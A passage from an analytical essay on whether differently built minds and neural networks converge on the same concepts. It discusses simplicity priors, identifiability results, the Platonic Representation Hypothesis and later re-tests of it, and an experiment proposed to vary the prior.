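So an ordinary network has a prior that looks like a preference for short descriptions. It is harder to say how close this prior is to any particular universal prior. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity with a file-compression method that looks for repetition, and Zenil argues that such methods detect statistical regularities and miss most others. The encoding objection also applies, because the 128 bits depend on the order in which one lists the inputs. The study also changed the prior by adjusting the range of the random weights. With a large enough range, the networks entered a chaotic regime, in which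 the preference for simple functions weakened and they generalised worse.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) found an even more direct way to change the bias towards simplicity. In *Neural Redshift*, they examined untrained networks with different components and concluded that networks have no inherent bias towards simplicity. The bias depends on components such as the activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its total input. Networks that use the popular ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, favour simple functions. With other components, the researchers could build networks that favour almost any level of complexity.

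If two networks differ only in their activation function, their code differs by one line, so a program that describes one needs only a few more bits to describe the other. But the networks themselves have no short interpreters for each other, because a network of fixed size can't load a description of a different network and run it. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't limit how far their rankings of models can differ. Real minds may be in a similar position when they rank models quickly and without deliberate thought. If so, a small difference in how two minds are built could produce a large difference between their priors.

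Experiments that compare networks of different designs on the same task give more support to convergence. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained networks to learn the meanings of quantifiers. The networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is true of small and large numbers but not of those in between. Later experiments with many more quantifiers gave largely the same order of difficulty for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and for LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one step at a time. They propose that all sufficiently general learners share one order of difficulty, much as universal machines share one complexity up to a constant. They add that this is false unless restricted to sufficiently natural meanings, and that finding the right restriction is the central problem of their programme. Both designs also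 received the meanings in the same encoding and learned by the same general method of gradually adjusting weights, so the experiments don't show whether the agreement would hold if those differed.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, a follow-up by Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), suggests why the priors of successful networks might be similar. They used an automatic search to find the activation function that worked best on each of several tasks. For image recognition, the search found functions almost identical to ReLU and its close relatives, which engineers had already chosen by trial and error. For data in tables, some numerical predictions and learning certain algorithms, it found functions that favour more complicated models and worked better than ReLU.

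Selection can thus make two priors more alike when the tasks are the same, even if nothing in their construction requires it, and less alike when the tasks differ. A defender of realistic priors can count on selection to make priors more alike only for minds that face similar problems, and sceptics such as Harwood already accept that minds with similar goals will form similar concepts.

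## Whether minds that predict alike also form the same concepts

Two minds may come to make the same predictions because they have plenty of data, similar priors or both. But as Quine argued, many different internal models can fit the same observations equally well. So even if good predictions need good concepts, matching predictions don't show that two minds share the same concepts.

Quine's best-known example is a linguist who hears the speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since wherever there is one there is the other. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem, but they think that concepts largely converge in practice. They point out that people manage to talk to each other, that neural networks seem to contain recognisable human concepts, and that engineers can graft part of one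 network onto another. They therefore take Quine's argument as a reason to look for an explanation of convergence rather than as a reason to think it unlikely.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two circuits that give the same output for every setting of four switches. One circuit computes whether the first two switches match and whether the last two match, then outputs 1 if the two answers are the same. The other also computes whether the first two match, but it computes its output directly from all four switches, so no part of it represents whether the last two match.

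We can still translate between the two circuits' concepts. The last two switches match exactly when the second circuit's answer about the first two equals that circuit's output. But Geiger and colleagues show that any reversible function of a system's variables gives another set of variables that describes the system equally well. If every such function counts as a translation, even a scrambled copy of a concept is translatable, so the test is too easy to pass. A useful test has to limit which translations count, for instance by their length or mathematical form.

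### When equal predictions fix the representation

Identifiability theory asks how much a model's predictions reveal about its internal representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study this question for a family that includes language models and image classifiers. (This is Beatrix Nielsen, not the Nielsen who worked with Stewart on merging.) A model in this family turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and has another list of M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. It then predicts

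P(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

If two such models give the same probability to every output for every input, then one model's f(x) is a fixed invertible matrix times the other's. To see why, pick a reference output y₀. The formula implies

log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models make the same predictions, the left-hand side of the equation is the same for both. Writing the equation for M different outputs gives M linear equations for f(x), and solving them expresses one model's f(x) in terms of the other's. This requires a *diversity condition*: the inputs and outputs must together use all M dimensions. Language models can easily meet it. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer dimensions.

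The theorem avoids Quine's problem by requiring both models to have the same number of dimensions and to calculate their predictions from f(x) in the same way. It covers only the last step before the prediction, and Nielsen and colleagues describe the equivalent question for earlier layers as open. A linear translation also allows one model to store a gear's speed and temperature while the other stores two mixtures of them, a difference that the natural abstraction hypothesis excludes.

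### Nearly equal predictions

Real models' predictions never match exactly, and the result does not hold when they only nearly match. For example, one classifier might arrange ten kinds of object in a circle, with trucks next to cars. A second might use the same positions but assign them to different objects, so that trucks are next to horses. If both are very confident, each gives almost all the probability to the right answer, so their predictions nearly match even when they disagree about which wrong answer is the next most likely.

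Nielsen and colleagues prove that the difference in predictions can shrink to zero in this way while the representations stay as different as before. They measure the difference by the KL divergence, which is the average extra log loss from using one model's predictions when the other's are correct. In their numerical example, they make the models more confident by lengthening the vectors g(y):

| Length of g(y) | KL divergence | Similarity up to a linear map (maximum 1) |
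|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Defenders of universal induction have a merging theorem about total variation distance, which also shrinks to zero in this construction. Proving that two minds' predictions merge therefore does not establish the kind of closeness that would make their representations similar. The 2026 overview *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* cites theorems showing that representations converge at the global optimum of several training objectives, given suitable data. But the construction by Nielsen and colleagues shows that two models can both score arbitrarily close to the optimum without having similar representations.

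Something similar happens in training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes using two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks ended up between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a linear similarity of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was above 1.1, more than in the first row of the table. Because their predictions differed, they are weaker evidence against the inference than the constructed pair.

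Models whose predictions are close enough on a stricter measure of distance do have similar representations. This measure compares the logarithms of the probabilities, so it distinguishes a model that rates "horse" a thousand times less likely than "truck" from one that rates it a million times less likely. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound is uninformative once 2Mε reaches 1, so for a model with 1,000 dimensions, ε must be below 0.0005. The networks trained on photographs were too far apart for the bound to apply. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks were closer to each other on this measure and had more similar representations.

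Two minds may need to agree about very unlikely outcomes before their predictions reveal a shared structure. Evidence about those outcomes is by definition rare, so the prior has more influence on predictions about them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known empirical case for convergence. It proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks recover the things that cast them.

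Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking which items each one treats as similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted how many picture–caption pairs appeared in both lists. Language models that predicted text better matched vision models more closely. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks also matched one another more closely than the weaker ones did.

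They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can represent more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the first explanation with a theorem that representations can converge if the tasks span the space underlying the data. But adding tasks or capacity can't determine which model a network learns when several do equally well on every task. A preference for simplicity can lead networks to the same model if they measure simplicity in similar ways. The choice of reference machine therefore affects the only proposed cause of convergence that could overcome Quine's problem.

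### Corrected measures and larger samples

Several groups have since checked the evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations are unrelated. One reason is that unrelated representations look somewhat alike if they have many dimensions and the sample is small. Another is that researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

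To make their correction, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, repeat the whole calculation, and count only the similarity above what the shuffled data produce. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items are close neighbours, but not in how far apart items are.

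*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact similarities, while the nearest-neighbour measure covers small neighbourhoods and does not depend on exact similarities. The study therefore compares the shortest network of links that joins all the items in each model, counting only which items are linked. Agreement on these links survived the correction and generally rose with the models' ability. When the lengths of the links also had to agree, the scores fell and the trend flattened. On this evidence, the models share relations across the whole collection but differ in the distances between items.

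A larger sample further weakened the evidence that vision and language models converge. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 picture–caption pairs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) used 15 million, and the average overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent for one vision model and one language model. Pairs of models that both used images or both used text kept an overlap of between 35 and 62 per cent. In a small sample, a photograph of a car may have only a handful of other vehicles to match, and both models will pick those. With more cars to choose from, the vision model might pick one in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

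Agreement between vision and language models did not fall when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest one per cent of items instead of the nearest ten items. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among the 55 language models they tested, the newer ones did not continue the original upward trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

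The captions may explain part of that last result. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) compares 21 language models with a recent vision model. The correlation between a language model's agreement with the vision model and its score on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions but 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. These tests again used 1,024 items, so they show the trend returning only for broad similarities.

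*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) shows how much a single caption can distort a comparison. Each caption leaves out parts of a scene, which lowers the measured agreement more for some language models than for others. Kutlu used several captions per scene to estimate this effect for 16 language models. From just two captions per video clip, the method predicted the agreement that averaging 6, 12 or 18 captions would give, with an average error of at most 0.004. Correcting for the effect also changed the models' ranking. With single captions, a model with 22 million parameters beat every model with seven billion, but after the correction it fell behind a whole family of language models on the video clips.

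The re-tests weaken the claim that networks are approaching one common representation. They weaken the natural abstraction hypothesis less, because it concerns concepts such as "car" and allows minds to differ in which further details they track. Two models can also score low on nearest-neighbour similarity when a simple translation exists between them. For example, if one model stores speed and temperature and another stores the same two numbers with temperature multiplied by a hundred, the nearest neighbours can change completely. Agreement about which pictures are similar does not show that two models use the same latents to explain them.

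### Shared data, designs and training methods

Where networks do agree, the reason may be their similar data, designs and training methods rather than the structure of the world. Nearly all of them learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Someone who captions a photograph "dog" already has the concept, so two networks that both acquire it may have learned it from people instead of finding it independently. Networks also tend to have similar designs, and nearly all learn by gradually adjusting weights to reduce an error.

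*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between untrained language models and only 0.612 between trained ones. Training made the models less alike, and the paper attributes much of their similarity to their shared design. These scores need careful interpretation, because an untrained network still preserves some of the similarities in its input, and CKA is one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated. But the scores show that a high CKA between two networks of the same design doesn't prove that they learned the same thing.

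*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends convergence by arguing that comparing vision models with language models avoids some of this overlap. But it concedes that today's large models can't be trained on completely independent data, and that separating the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open question. People select both the pictures and the words, so even models trained on no common files may have learned the same human categories.

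Comparing networks with macaque brains is a more independent test, because evolution and development produced those brains without human captions or the usual training algorithm. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, review evidence that networks trained to recognise objects can predict much of the activity in the object-recognition area of a macaque's brain. But they acknowledge that natural images, the shared task and the network's design might be enough to explain the match.

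They propose to test this by keeping the data and the design fixed and varying the changes in conditions, such as lighting or viewpoint, that a network is exposed to. The simpler explanation is sufficient if the match with the brain depends only on how well the network does its task, but not if it also depends on whether the network has been exposed to the same kinds of change as the animal. This would be informative about brains, but an animal's range of experience is itself a kind of data, so a positive result would not separate the effect of the world's structure from the effect of the data's structure.

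A test has to vary the world and the learner independently to make that separation. Simulated worlds would allow this, because the experimenter knows which quantities are natural latents and no person has to choose scenes or write labels. One group of networks, with very different designs, training methods and sensors, could learn about the same world. A second group, all of one design, could learn about worlds with different natural latents. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that concepts will translate between networks in the first group but not in the second. If shared designs and training methods explain the agreement, the result should be the opposite.

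### An experiment that varies the prior

That test would still not settle how much the choice of reference machine matters, because two different designs may have similar priors. A decisive experiment would hold the data fixed, change the prior by a known amount and measure how hard it is to translate between the resulting concepts.

For example, two programs could search for short models of the same simulated gears. One would use an ordinary programming language, U. The other would use V, which is the same except for an added one-bit command that calculates a particular mixture of speed and temperature. If specifying the mixture takes k bits, translating between the languages adds about k bits to program length, counting both directions. The experimenter can raise this number step by step by choosing mixtures with more digits. Both programs would receive the same observations in the same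 encoding and keep searching until their predictions matched closely, including for unlikely outcomes.

The experimenter would then look for the shortest program that calculates one learner's latents from the other's, and would do this in both directions because a translation may exist in only one. Each program would have to be short compared with the latents. Comparing pairs of learners that use the same language but make different random choices would show how much the translations vary when the prior does not change.

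If the translations lengthen steadily as k increases, even after the predictions match, the learners' concepts depend on their machines, as sceptics expect. If the translations stay short until k is large, the best models beat their rivals by enough to remain the best despite moderate differences between machines. Repeating the experiment in a world with no good natural latent would show whether natural latents keep the translations short. When its conditions hold, the natural latent theorem guarantees that a translation exists in at least one direction, but not that it is short.

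Such a search is practical only for very small models, and it can find only upper limits on the length of a translation. Changing a neural network's activation function or the range of its initial weights changes the prior, but nobody knows by how many bits, except perhaps for networks small enough to sample at random.

Some existing studies partly address this question. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes research on variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few latent variables and reconstruct the input from them. Encoders with different settings and learning objectives had similar representations in every layer except those that give the means and variances of the latent variables. Those layers contain the network's explicit latents, so this result favours the sceptics, although representations with a low similarity score could still be easy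 to translate into one another.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of networks that started with identical weights. One network in each pair learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence. By analogy with Young's result about past data, we can treat the difference in earlier training as a difference in priors.

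In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks were at least 97 per cent accurate, and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their representations still differed by 0.139 on a CKA-based scale where 0 means perfect agreement. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the difference was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps, so more of the same data had not removed it. The result was similar when both networks saw all ten digits from the start but saw upright and rotated images in opposite orders.

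Mutlu then tested whether the two representations contained the same information about the digits by training a linear classifier on each. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the classifiers' average accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points. With 50 examples per digit, they differed by 0.58 points. The same information was available in both representations, but it was slightly easier to extract from one.

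This is the closest match to the proposed experiment, and it partly supports each side. Different histories left lasting differences in representation, but both networks kept the distinctions that the task required. However, the matched networks' predictions still differed on about 3 per cent of images. The classifiers also recovered categories that people had supplied as labels, and did not translate one network's internal variables into the other's. The experiment did not measure how far apart the two priors were, either. A closer test would fit a small program to calculate one network's internal variables from the other's, and record how the program's length changes as the networks' histories diverge.
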